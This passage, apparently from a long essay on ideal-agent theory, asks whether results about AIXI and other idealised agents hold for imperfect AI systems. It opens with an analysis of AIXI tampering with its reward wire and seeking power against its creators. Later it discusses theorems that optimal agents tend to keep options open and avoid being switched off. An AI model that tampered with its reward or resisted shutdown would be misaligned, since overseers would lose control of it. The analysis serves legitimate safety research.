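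Suppose AIXI tampers with the wire for one cycle. If its reward is the number on the wire, it gets 1 in every cycle, for a total of 100. If its reward is the teacher's opinion, it loses one cycle's reward and goes back to work, for a total of 69.3. The average is about 84.7, so it tampers, unless it expects the attempt to reduce its reward in some other way. In a real machine, the number that reaches the agent is the number on the wire. AIXI tries tampering out of the same curiosity that made it try button B, and better predictions and longer plans only strengthen the incentive.

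*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that AIXI would arguably seek power to the detriment of its creators, whatever rewards they chose to give it, and extends the theory to agents with other utility functions. The designer of such an agent specifies how good each possible history is, so the agent need not pursue a reward signal, but someone still has to write a utility function that captures what people want.

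How far the argument applies to actual AI systems is disputed. Developers now use reward mostly as a training signal to get the behaviour they want. A system trained this way doesn't have to pursue reward itself, and developers who see it exploiting the signal can change the signal. They also often train in short episodes with a fairly secure reward channel, which leaves less opportunity for the long plans that make tampering worthwhile. In Hutter's setting for AIXI, nobody is using the reward to communicate anything. But an AI system that learned continually over long periods, with reward as its goal, would be much closer to that setting.

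AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation that started in 2026 with Wyeth among its members, is relying on that resemblance. It wants to use variants of AIXI to make a stronger technical case that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and to develop safer agents, partly based on Cohen's cautious versions of AIXI. It then plans to test the dangers and the remedies on agents built from language models. It doesn't intend to train language models to be more like AIXI, and would if anything advise against it.

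The founders believe that long-horizon agents that keep learning by reinforcement "converge towards some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful. They admit that this claim needs to be made more rigorous, and they are unsure how closely or by what route such agents will converge. Wyeth provisionally takes the more modest position that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to contain the problems of aligning a superintelligence, which could be true even if real agents don't approach AIXI.

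Work on bad priors exposes a gap in the stronger claim. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy, there is a reference machine whose AIXI earns almost exactly the same reward in every environment. An agent that does nothing therefore performs almost the same as some version of AIXI. To turn convergence into a prediction, its defenders will have to say which version they mean and why training should lead to it.

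## Whether results about ideal agents hold for agents that fall short

Even if we knew which version of AIXI or other ideal agent a training process leads towards, we would need premise 3 to predict anything about the systems the process produces. Premise 3 is that what holds of the ideal holds roughly of agents near it. Economists have had reason to distrust such inferences since 1956, when Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the *general theory of second best*.

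### The theory of second best

An optimum usually has to meet several conditions at once. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if one of them can't be met, the best available outcome generally violates the others too. Meeting more of the conditions can therefore lead to a worse outcome.

Take a factory that is the only seller of a chemical and pollutes a river. It can sell q tonnes at a price of 12 − q dollars each. A tonne costs $2 to make and does $6 of damage downstream. In an ideal market the factory would have competitors, and polluters would pay for the damage. The net benefit is what the chemical is worth to its buyers, minus the costs of production and damage:

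| Market | Tonnes sold | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, free pollution | 5 | $7.50 |
| Competition, free pollution | 10 | −$10 |
| Monopoly, polluter pays | 2 | $6 |
| Competition, polluter pays | 4 | $8 |

From the top row, any single repair makes the outcome worse. A monopolist holds back output to keep its price up, which also limits the pollution. From the second row, creating a monopoly could even improve the outcome. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, though critical of the theory, states the general point that removing one violation need not help and adding another may.

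The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that if neither the ideal nor the true second best is within reach, meeting the ideal's conditions one at a time is the best policy under quite general assumptions. Lipsey (2012) rejects this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, because the effect of any single change depends on the circumstances. A designer relies on something like Ng's view when giving a machine one feature of an ideal agent, such as exact Bayesian updating, without fixing its other faults.

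*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) separates the theorem's mathematics from its economic interpretation and extends it to other fields. Wiens also thinks that its implications in any one field are more specific than people assume. The theorem matters only where the conditions interact. If the damage to the river didn't depend on how much the factory made, competition would be an improvement even if nobody dealt with the pollution. But an agent's beliefs, plans and later choices interact all the time.

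### Four Saturdays at the cinema

Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) describes an agent with two faults, where correcting one makes the other more harmful. A cinema shows films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to a viewer on four successive Saturdays, and she can see only one. She is impatient, so each Saturday she counts that night's film at full value and any later film at half its value. A patient viewer would wait for the film worth 13.

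The impatient viewer's choice depends on how she expects to behave later. If she is naive, she wrongly believes that she will be patient from next week on, so she compares tonight's film with half of 13. If she foresees her impatience, she works backwards. On the third Saturday she would take the 8, because half of 13 is only 6.5. On the second she would therefore compare 5 with half of 8 and take the 5. On the first she therefore compares 3 with half of 5 and takes the 3.

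| Saturday | Tonight's film | Value of waiting, if naive | Value of waiting, if foresighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 (waits) | 2.5 (goes) |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 (waits) | 4 (would go) |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (goes) | 6.5 (would go) |

The naive viewer sees the film worth 8, while the foresighted viewer, who has one fault rather than two, sees the film worth 3. She does worse even by her own impatient standard on the first Saturday, when a future film worth 8 counts as 4.

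Self-knowledge can also help. O'Donoghue and Rabin also consider an unpleasant task whose burden is 3, 5, 8 or 13, depending on which Saturday one does it. The naive person puts it off every week and ends up with a burden of 13. The foresighted person expects to keep putting it off, so she does it on the second Saturday, when the burden is 5. Curing the impatience helps in both cases, because a patient person who expects to be patient is right. So it matters which fault is corrected first, and one can't tell which it should be by looking only at the ideal viewer, who has neither.

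Agents close enough to the ideal behave like it here. A foresighted viewer who keeps more than 8/13 of the value of future films, about 62%, waits for the best one. But how close is close enough depends on the problem, and a small fault of fixed size can lose an agent almost all the available value if the horizon is long enough. Suppose each Saturday's film is 10% better than the last, and the viewer takes only 10% off the value of future films. Next week's film is then worth 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of tonight's, so she would go on the second-to-last Saturday. She foresees that, so she would go a week earlier, and by the same reasoning she ends up going to the first film. Over ten Saturdays she gets 1 where a patient viewer gets 2.4, and over fifty she gets 1 where a patient viewer gets 107. The naive viewer goes on the second-to-last Saturday and loses only 9%.

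The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that the achievable state closest to the ideal is also the best if we describe states by features that are valuable in themselves and more of each feature is always better. On that description, the film worth 8 is closer to the ideal than the film worth 3, which resolves the puzzle. Accurate foresight looked like progress only because we counted it as valuable in itself. But this doesn't help us predict how well an agent will do from its resemblance to the ideal, because we now have to measure that resemblance by the agent's results.

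### Becoming less incoherent

In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel defends a version of premise 3 for beliefs. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain is incoherent, because the two should sum to 1. A bookmaker could sell her two tickets at 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. She would lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Staffel asks whether becoming somewhat less incoherent would benefit such a person, or whether only full coherence would.

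She finds that it depends on the route. A common measure of inaccuracy takes the difference between each probability and the truth (1 for what happens, 0 for what doesn't), squares it and adds up the results. Here are the original probabilities and three ways to improve their coherence:

| Rain, no rain | Sure loss | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 20 cents | 0.52 | 0.52 |
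| 0.55, 0.55 | 10 cents | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.95, 0.15 | 10 cents | 0.025 | 1.625 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Moving to 0.55 and 0.55 halves the sure loss and makes her more accurate whether or not it rains. Moving to 0.95 and 0.15 also halves the sure loss, but makes her about three times as inaccurate as before if the day is dry. She is guaranteed both benefits if she moves in a straight line towards the nearest coherent probabilities, here 0.5 and 0.5, and measures distance and inaccuracy in matching ways. This is because the coherent probabilities form a set without dents or holes, which includes the perfectly accurate probabilities for each possible outcome. Moving straight towards the nearest point of such a set also brings her closer to every other point in it.

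Premise 3 needs this sort of result, because it specifies a kind of closeness, a direction and a benefit that grows as agents move in that direction. But finding the nearest coherent set of beliefs is a hard calculation for an agent with thousands of connected beliefs. The result also concerns beliefs in isolation. The foresighted filmgoer has the benefit that Staffel describes, since her beliefs about herself are more accurate than the naive filmgoer's, but combined with her impatience, those beliefs lead her to have a worse evening at the cinema.

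### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Proving results about imperfect agents directly avoids having to extend them from ideal agents. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) do this for the world model, one of the parts that Altair expects an ideal agent to have. They assume only that the agent is competent, and nothing about how it works or whether its preferences are coherent.

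The environment has finitely many states. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each action in each state has a fixed probability of producing each result, and a *world model* is a set of estimates of these probabilities. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. Competence is defined by two numbers, a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 72% of the time.

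An agent's choices can reveal its world model. Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes and then swings shut. The robot's goal is either to press a red button and then have the door open on at most k of 100 pushes, or to press a blue button and then have it open on more than k. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it does best by picking the likelier bet, and its first action shows which it picked. At k = 0 an ideal robot presses blue. As k rises, the red bet becomes more likely to succeed. At k = 29 the chances are 46% for red and 54% for blue, and at k = 30 they are 55% and 45%, so the ideal robot switches to red at 30. Subtracting a half from 30 and dividing by the 100 pushes gives an estimate of 0.295, close to the true 0.3. Repeating this for every action and result gives the whole model.

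An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong place, but not by much. If δ is 0.5, it can pick the worse bet only when that bet has at least half the chance of the better one. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate p̂ of a probability p is never more than

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A hundred pushes correspond to a depth of 201, since each push takes two subgoals and pressing the button takes one. For the stiff door this gives:

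| Failure rate δ | Estimates the robot's choices could yield | Largest error the formula allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.295 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 | 0.295 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 to 0.315 | 0.065 |
| 0.9 | 0.235 to 0.355 | 0.145 |
| 0.99 | 0.195 to 0.405 | 0.458 |

The result weakens gradually as the agent gets worse, and the formula gives the amount. Greater depth can make up for a higher failure rate. The guarantee is the same for a robot with δ = 0.9 that can handle a thousand pushes as for a perfect one that can handle a hundred. So an agent that usually fails at very long tasks must still contain a good model of its surroundings, provided it doesn't fail much more often than it has to.

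Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about what happens immediately need not contain any model, even if it is perfect. If all actions in a state led to the same results with the same probabilities, every choice would be optimal, so the agent's choices could not rule out any value for those probabilities. An agent can also meet the theorem's conditions without knowing about rare events. If the door opened on one push in a thousand, even an ideal robot would give the same answers about 100 pushes as it would if the door never opened.

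The assumption about δ is demanding because it concerns the agent's performance on its worst goal rather than its average performance. The proof uses only a small family of goals, like the bets on the door, but it needs all of them. A real agent might do well at nearly every goal but fail completely at a few, which makes δ equal to 1 and the bound uninformative. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents that broke the assumption. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, yet a simplified version of the method still recovered their models. For the best-trained agents, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, then levelled off at 0.031.

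These test agents planned with an explicit world model, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model the researchers built in, but not that a model emerges in agents built without one. The levelling off is consistent with this, because an agent that has taken 10,000 random steps has tried each combination of state and action only about 100 times, which leaves errors of roughly 0.03 in the agent's own model, however accurately the method recovers it.

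"Contain" also has a modest meaning here. The theorem establishes that the agent's policy determines the model, so somebody who could question the agent about enough goals could work the model out. A giant look-up table with a good answer for every goal would also contain a model in this sense. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they haven't shown that an agent uses the model to plan. Even so, they have shown more than the older theorems did, because, as they point out, one can assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. They similarly object that a controller that does the same thing in every situation can satisfy the *good regulator theorem* of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it.

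The formula is close to the correction for structure that Altair hopes to find. Its δ also measures how far performance falls short, but its n is the depth of goals rather than the length of a description. The formula covers only the world model, not a separate planner or a representation of values.

### Do agents near the ideal seek power?

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, most goals make it optimal to keep options open, which usually includes not getting switched off. Of the results about ideal agents, this one matters most in arguments about AI risk.

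The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent can go left, where it gets switched off, or right, where it can choose among three other final states, and it cares only about where it ends up. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in 6 of these, and one of the other states gets it in 18, so going right is optimal for three quarters of these goals. Turner and his co-authors define a state's power as the value an optimal agent could get from it, averaged over many possible goals. They extend the counting argument to environments in which one choice leads to a copy of the options another choice offers, plus more.

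In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that the argument hardly depends on optimality, so premise 3 is less essential than it seems, even though real agents aren't optimal. The argument requires an agent to be *retargetable*, which means roughly that if one swaps two outcomes in its goal, its choices swap accordingly. The noisy chooser with precision β is retargetable. Averaged over the 24 goals, she reaches each final state equally often, so she ends up switched off a quarter of the time, whatever her precision. The same is true of an agent with a minus sign in front of its utility function, which always seeks the worst outcome, because the worst outcome also lies to the right for 18 of the 24 goals.

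The conclusion thus holds even for agents that fall far short of the ideal, because it depends on little of what makes an agent ideal. It does require the agent to choose among final states. An agent that tosses a coin at the first fork gets switched off half the time, and one that turns left out of habit, whatever its goal, gets switched off every time.

Turner and his co-authors warned in 2021 that they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power, and that learned policies are rarely optimal. The later theorem addresses only part of that concern. It is about how many settings of an agent's goals lead to power-seeking, but training doesn't pick settings at random, and developers try to influence which ones it picks. Turner has since complained that people cite the 2021 paper as if it described trained systems, and has spoken of wanting to retract it.

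In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) objects that the earlier theorems assume too much about goals and environments, in particular that the agent maximises a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less. He asks instead what we can predict about an agent that maximises expected utility when we know nothing about its goals. He defines an agent as having more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over final outcomes. He treats the agent's utilities as random, and assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

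Whether such an agent seeks power depends on how we define "a wider range". If one door lets it choose between two outcomes and another offers the same two and a third, it strictly prefers the larger set when the third outcome is its favourite. Otherwise it is indifferent, and we can suppose it tosses a coin. If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it therefore picks the larger set two times in three. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is certain to choose it. Tarsney argues that survival usually counts as an increase in power, because an agent that stays alive and does nothing can get nearly the same results as a dead one. Free information also counts, since the agent can always ignore it.

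But many situations cannot be ranked by power. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, while the rest stay at 8.3% each. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 0.92 from the second. An agent that cares about only one outcome has an 11% chance of getting it with the first option and 25% with the second. Which option gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goal. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will probably choose.

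He adds that this matters less if an agent can get absolute or nearly absolute power, because almost any goal benefits from being able to bring about almost anything. He thinks the theorem may predict little in a world where many strong parties keep one another in check, and where seeking power is risky and requires giving up other things the agent wants. Power also doesn't always come at someone else's expense. If a group of friends will happily eat any pizza that one of them suggests, each of them has complete power over the order.

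Tarsney's agents maximise expected utility exactly, and he is sceptical of the argument that exploitation by money pumps will push real agents into doing so. For some of his results, the difference between ideal and noisy agents is large. An ideal agent is certain to take an option that extends its possibilities in every direction, even if it gains only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The noisy chooser with β = 10 takes that option only 52.5% of the time. When an option moves the agent from very little power to almost absolute power, raising its expected utility from 0.3 to nearly 1, the same noisy chooser takes it 99.9% of the time. The prediction that carries over best to imperfect agents is therefore the one about nearly absolute power, which is also the case that worries people about superintelligence. This does not show that an AI system will have that opportunity or that its goals will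 be anything like a random draw, and Tarsney defends neither claim.

### The same choices from different parts

All these results concern what an agent does or how well it does it, but Altair's programme also needs conclusions about what is inside the agent. In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that almost every theory of how people approximate rationality has a rival that fits the same evidence but divides the mind into significantly different parts.

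Her example is a diner who slightly prefers aubergine to Xi'an noodles. When the diner notices that the restaurant also serves Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles, she is drawn to the Xi'an noodles instead. Psychologists have observed many such reversals. They look irrational because an option she won't choose should not change her ranking of the other two.

Andrew Howes and colleagues proposed in 2016 that the diner has a fixed and perfectly consistent ranking of dishes, but sees it only through noise. The Xi'an noodles clearly beat a similar dish, which is some evidence that they rank high, so it is sensible for her to take that into account. Aronowitz calls this the *structural* model. Her *dispositional* model, adapted from an idea of Thomas Icard's, keeps the same mathematics but has no hidden ranking. The diner's preferences are just her tendency to come up with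 one answer or another. Icard compares this to a Galton board, where balls fall through rows of pegs and pile up in a bell curve, although the curve isn't stored anywhere in the board.

The two models take the same inputs and produce the same choices, but they differ in how they represent the diner as rational. In the structural model, her preferences are consistent and she does the best she can with what she knows of them, but her choices don't always reflect them. In the dispositional model, her choices always reflect her preferences, which shift with the menu. An ideal agent would have consistent preferences, do the best it can with what it knows of them, and always make choices that reflect them.

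Aronowitz considers three ways to decide between the models and doubts that any of them works. The theory of ideal agents doesn't specify an agent's inner workings, so it can't settle the choice. The argument from sure losses, for instance, rules out any arrangement of parts that accepts the bad bets, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining arrangements an agent should have. Choosing the model that makes the diner more nearly ideal would require weighing consistent preferences against choices that match one's preferences, and there is no obvious way to do that. Researchers also can't choose a theory on the grounds that it makes people look rational, since they are partly trying to find out whether people are rational.

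Brain scans would not settle whether a diner stores a ranking of dishes or merely tends to produce one, because there is no agreed criterion for which patterns of brain activity would count as each. Preferring the simpler explanation helps only in extreme cases, and most human choices lie between them. If people chose almost at random, it would be odd to suppose that they had a perfect ranking they could hardly ever see, and if they chose almost completely consistently, it would be odd to deny that they had a ranking.

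This affects any attempt to measure agent structure from behaviour alone. Altair's score struct(π) is a function of the policy π, so both diners would get the same score, although one has a separate representation of values and the other arguably doesn't. Limiting the length of the policy's description doesn't help, since both diners run the same calculations. Looking inside an agent helps to find out which calculations it performs, but someone still has to decide which of them to call its preferences. The world-model theorem doesn't face this difficulty because it states only that the policy determines a model, not where the agent keeps it.

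Aronowitz thinks that the missing criterion has to come from standards made for imperfect agents, such as efficiency or how an agent improves as it learns. Her example is a *non-deterministic* Turing machine, an idealised computer that in effect follows many lines of calculation at once. An ordinary Turing machine can compute everything that this one can, so a theory that ignores time gives no reason to distinguish them. But the ordinary machine may need vastly more steps, so a machine's internal workings matter a great deal once each step takes time.

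## Ideals that count the cost of thinking

If thinking takes time, an agent that thinks for longer can do worse than one that acts sooner on a rougher calculation. Some researchers therefore include an agent's limits in the definition of the ideal, rather than using them only to explain why the agent falls short of it. On this view, a chess player with three minutes for a whole game is ideal if she makes the best possible use of that time, even if she doesn't match the perfect play of Shannon's complete search.

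### Simon's objection

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected to the "economic man" of standard theory. Such a person has to attach a value to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know what each action will lead to, or at least the probability of each result. Simon saw no evidence that people can or do make these calculations in any complex situation. He allowed that the unconscious mind might be better at them than the conscious one, though nobody had shown that it was.

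Herbert Simon proposed treating limits on calculation like limits on speed. An animal's top speed restricts what it can choose to do, but no theorist calls the animal irrational for not running faster. Simon wrote that part of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin" of the organism, and that this part includes the organism's capacity to calculate.

Simon's alternative was an agent that sets an *aspiration level* and takes the first option that meets it. He called this *satisficing* a year later. His example is a house owner who considers $15,000 acceptable. Suppose he gets one offer a day for four days, each equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and must take the last if he has refused the others. Simon's appendix explains how to find the best acceptance price for each day. It equals what the owner can expect to get from the remaining days, so he works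 backwards from the last day. The prices for the first three days are about $16,950, $16,250 and $15,000, and the house sells for $17,417 on average. An owner who takes the first offer above $15,000 gets $17,188 on average, only 1.3% less, and doesn't need to know how likely each offer is.

He does need a sensible aspiration level. If he set it at $19,000, he would get about $16,220 on average, and at $11,000 he would get about $15,500. Simon expected people to raise their aspirations when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower them when they are not. Simon also tried a similar method on two chess positions, looking only for moves that lead to a clearly won position. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ sequences, but he had to examine fewer than 100.

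### The best program for a machine

Satisficing describes how an agent can manage with little calculation, but not how well any agent could manage with the calculation it has. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian, two computer scientists, supplied a definition. A perfectly rational agent follows the best of all policies:

π* = arg max_π V(π, E)

A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the best of all programs that its machine can run:

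l* = arg max_{l ∈ L(M)} V(l, M, E)

- E is a set of environments, each with a probability.
- V is the expected utility of the history that results.
- M is the machine, and L(M) is the set of programs that fit on it.

The environment keeps changing while the program runs, so V already accounts for the effects of thinking too long. A program that searches the whole tree of a chess game picks perfect moves, but in a tournament it runs out of time and loses before making its first move. Russell and Subramanian imagine a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory. The number of programs that fit has about 20 million digits. At least one of those programs has the best expected results in tournament play, though Russell and Subramanian admit they can't say which.

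The definition avoids a regress in earlier proposals. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after subtracting the cost of deliberation. But choosing the best line of thought before each decision also requires thought, which takes time too. Russell and Subramanian judge the whole program over its whole life, so their assessment includes every step, even those that decide what to think about.

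The paper's main example is a machine that sorts letters by reading the postcodes. Letters arrive at irregular intervals. A larger neural network reads more accurately but takes longer. In a simulation, the best program ran a quick network first and then slower ones, so that it had some answer whenever the next letter came. At about six letters a minute, it did 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

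In this approach, a designer follows the theory of second best by looking for the best agent among those that fit the machine, rather than trimming the perfect agent until it fits. Russell and Subramanian suspect that designs made to eventually give the right answer are poor starting points for that search, though they say they haven't proved it.

### How long to think

A small calculation shows how a bounded ideal relates to an unbounded one. Suppose that thinking for a time t produces a decision of quality 1 − e^(−t), where 1 is a perfect decision, and that each unit of time costs c. The net value is

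1 − e^(−t) − ct

The agent should stop thinking when the quality gained per unit of time, e^(−t), falls to c, the penalty per unit of time. Setting e^(−t) = c gives t = ln(1/c). If c is 1 or more, the agent should not think at all.

| Cost of time c | Best thinking time | Quality | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

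When the time cost c is 0.1, an agent that thought until its decision quality reached 0.99 would get a net value of only 0.53. As c falls to zero, the highest achievable net value approaches 1, which is what an agent with unlimited computing power would get. The gap between them is c(1 + ln(1/c)), so dividing c by ten removes somewhat less than nine tenths of it.

The agent's behaviour at the limit depends on whether the penalty on time, c, falls to zero or the machine's speed, k, grows without bound. As c falls, the agent thinks for longer and longer. At c = 0 it would never act, because a little more thought always helps. If k grows instead, the quality after thinking for time t is 1 − e^(−kt), and the best thinking time, ln(k/c)/k, shrinks towards zero. The limit is the agent of decision theory, who acts at once and perfectly. The net value depends only on c/k, so it is the same in both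 cases, and performance alone would not reveal the difference.

The example assumes that more thought leads towards the right decision, which is false for the robot with the mistaken map. It also assumes that the cost of time is constant, which Russell and Subramanian call a useful approximation for short periods. A hard deadline would change the answer. The example's most generous assumption is that the agent knows c and the quality curve in advance and can calculate, at no cost, when to stop thinking. Simon's central argument was that organisms generally don't know these costs.

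### When a faster machine makes up the difference

For most machines and tasks, nobody can find the exact best program, so Russell and Subramanian define a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, its worst-case performance is at least as good as any program's on the original machine, for all environments above some level of complexity.

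Suppose the thinker of the last example has the best program for her machine. A slower program, whose quality is only 1 − e^(−t/2), has a net value of 0.48 when the cost c is 0.1, compared with 0.67 for hers. On a machine twice as fast, it would match her program's net value at every cost, so doubling the speed makes up for its only fault. Another program has a systematic error and reaches a quality of 0.9(1 − e^(−t)). Once c falls to 0.01, no machine is fast enough for this program to catch up, because its net value can never exceed 0.9 and the best program already gets 0.94.

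The factor k must also stay the same as problems get harder. Sorting a million names takes about 20 million comparisons with a good method and 500 billion with a naive one, so the naive method needs a machine 25,000 times as fast to finish in the same time. For a billion names, the machine must be about 17 million times as fast. Russell and Subramanian show that the usual notion of an efficient algorithm in computer science is a special case of their standard.

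They also prove that a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing a deadline in advance, if there is a signal when it arrives. The program runs the best one-second procedure, then the best two-second procedure, then those for four seconds, eight seconds and so on. If the deadline comes just before the eight-second procedure finishes, the program has run for almost 15 seconds, and its latest result is from the four-second procedure. Since 15 seconds is less than four times four seconds, a machine four times as fast is enough to make up the difference.

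### Deriving a bias

In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to people. A *heuristic* is a simple procedure for reaching a judgement or a decision. The *resource-rational* heuristic h* is the best one that a given brain can carry out once the effort is paid for:

h* = arg max_h ( E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the time and effort] )

A researcher starts by stating the problem that some mental ability solves. She then proposes which elementary operations the mind can use and how much time or effort each takes, derives the procedure that best balances performance against effort, and compares its predictions with how people behave. If the predictions don't match, she revises the problem or the assumed limits and tries again.

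One bias that Lieder and Griffiths explain this way is *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to the number they started from. In their model, a person begins with a first guess and repeatedly considers small random changes, which she accepts or rejects depending on how plausible they make the answer. If she went on forever, her answers would follow the beliefs of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, whatever her first guess was. But each change takes time, so she stops early, while her answer is still biased toward her first guess.

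In a version without the randomness, someone estimates the temperature at which water boils on top of Mount Everest, and what she knows would lead her to 70 °C if she thought for long enough. She starts from the familiar 100 °C. Each adjustment halves the distance to 70, and she thinks it is worth the effort only if it brings her at least 2 degrees closer. She moves to 85, 77.5 and 73.75, and then stops because the next step would bring her less than 2 degrees closer. If somebody had first suggested 40 °C, she would have stopped at 66.25. If she were in a hurry and only made adjustments of at least 5 degrees, she would stop at 77.5 when starting from 100 and at 62.5 when starting from 40.

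An ideal reasoner's answer would not depend on the starting point, but here the dependence results from stopping at the best moment. According to Lieder and Griffiths, many observed anchoring effects fit this pattern. The fit does not prove that people use this procedure, because other procedures might produce the same effects.

### Approximations can be intractable too

Defenders of Bayesian theories of the mind often grant that exact updating takes too much calculation and say that the brain approximates it. In 2011 Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij replied that approximation doesn't solve the problem in general, because computer scientists have proved that it can be as intractable as exact updating.

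Suppose a lamp lights if 100 switches, set by coin tosses, satisfy a long list of conditions. A faulty wire can also light the lamp by itself, with a probability of 1 in 2¹¹⁰. When the lamp is on, the probability that the switches caused it is at least 99.9% if even one of their 2¹⁰⁰ settings satisfies the conditions, and zero if none does. So an estimate guaranteed to be within 40 percentage points would reveal whether such a setting exists. No known method can always determine this quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

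Kwisthout and his co-authors left open the possibility that brains reason in a Bayesian way. They recommended looking for restrictions that make the problem easy, such as a small number of relevant variables, and checking whether the situations people face meet those restrictions. A defender of bounded optimality can add that her standard doesn't require a program to come close to Bayesian answers. Some program is the best that the machine can run, even if it does badly on the lamp.

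That reply is correct, but it weakens the link between the two ideals. If the only known method is to try every combination of switch settings, a machine a thousand times as fast can handle just ten more switches in the same time. The bounded agent may still approach the unbounded one as computers get faster, but so slowly that we can learn little from the limit about any machine anyone could build.

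Levine models a limited reasoner differently, as one who can hold only beliefs from some simple family and adopts the one nearest to the exact Bayesian answer. If the family contains every possible belief, the reasoner is an exact Bayesian. With a smaller family, the nearest belief can be odd. Suppose two friends always go out together, and the evidence makes it equally likely that both will come or neither will. If the reasoner must treat their decisions as independent, the nearest belief by Levine's measure is either certainty that both will come or certainty that neither will. Any less confident belief in the family gives some chance to one friend coming alone, and because the exact answer rules that out, such a belief is infinitely far from it by this measure.

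### Who looks for the best program?

Finding the best program may be much harder than making the decisions it is for. In the personal computer example, the number of possible programs has 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian concede that strict bounded optimality is probably achievable only for simple classes of programs. For their simple machines, though, they can say how close a learning procedure gets to the optimum. If each learned component is within 0.02 of the best one of its speed, and estimates of the components' quality are off by at most 0.01, the assembled program falls short of the optimum by at most 0.04.

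Lieder and Griffiths answer that people don't have to solve the problem themselves. Evolution, childhood development and learning have done most of the searching, and a person only carries out the simple heuristic that resulted. The effort of a long search also matters less if the result is used for thousands of decisions. When critics demanded that a resource-rational person always find the best balance between effort and accuracy, Lieder and Griffiths replied that this would take even more calculation than making the best decisions. A good rule for when to stop thinking works well on average, but it will sometimes make a person too hasty and sometimes too slow.

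This moves the difficulty to evolution and learning, which have limits of their own, so Lieder and Griffiths accept that people's heuristics will not be perfectly resource-rational. They add that if many mechanisms perform almost equally well, nothing pushes the mind towards the best one. The logit chooser had the same trouble with near-ties, but here near-ties affect how people think as well as what they choose.

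### When every behaviour is optimal

If a vending machine can run only one program, that program is bounded-optimal whatever it does, because there is no alternative. Similarly, a psychologist who may assume any limits can choose ones that make any behaviour the best available. In a commentary published with the article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complain that Lieder and Griffiths put no restriction on what counts as a constraint. Models of decisions limit time, models of memory limit storage, and models of reasoning limit the number of variables, so the models may have little in common. The commentators would rather use one limit in all of them, the amount of information that a mental process can transmit.

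Lieder and Griffiths reply that the brain's limits are real and that researchers can measure them independently. Where researchers have to estimate a limit from behaviour, they should test the model on behaviour it was not built to explain. This is the right test, but Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that measuring such limits is still difficult, which makes the models hard to refute in practice. People do sometimes fall short of the ideal under this method. In one kind of perceptual task, they gather more evidence before deciding than they would under the best trade-off.

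Two other commentators, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, dismissed the idea that people make this trade-off optimally. Lieder and Griffiths answered that they had not set out to show that people are rational, and that they assume optimality only to narrow the search for mental mechanisms. A method can be useful for that purpose, but its successes then give little support to the claim that real agents move towards an ideal, because the researcher started by assuming the ideal and adjusted the limits until it fitted people's behaviour.

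### What the bounded ideal still borrows

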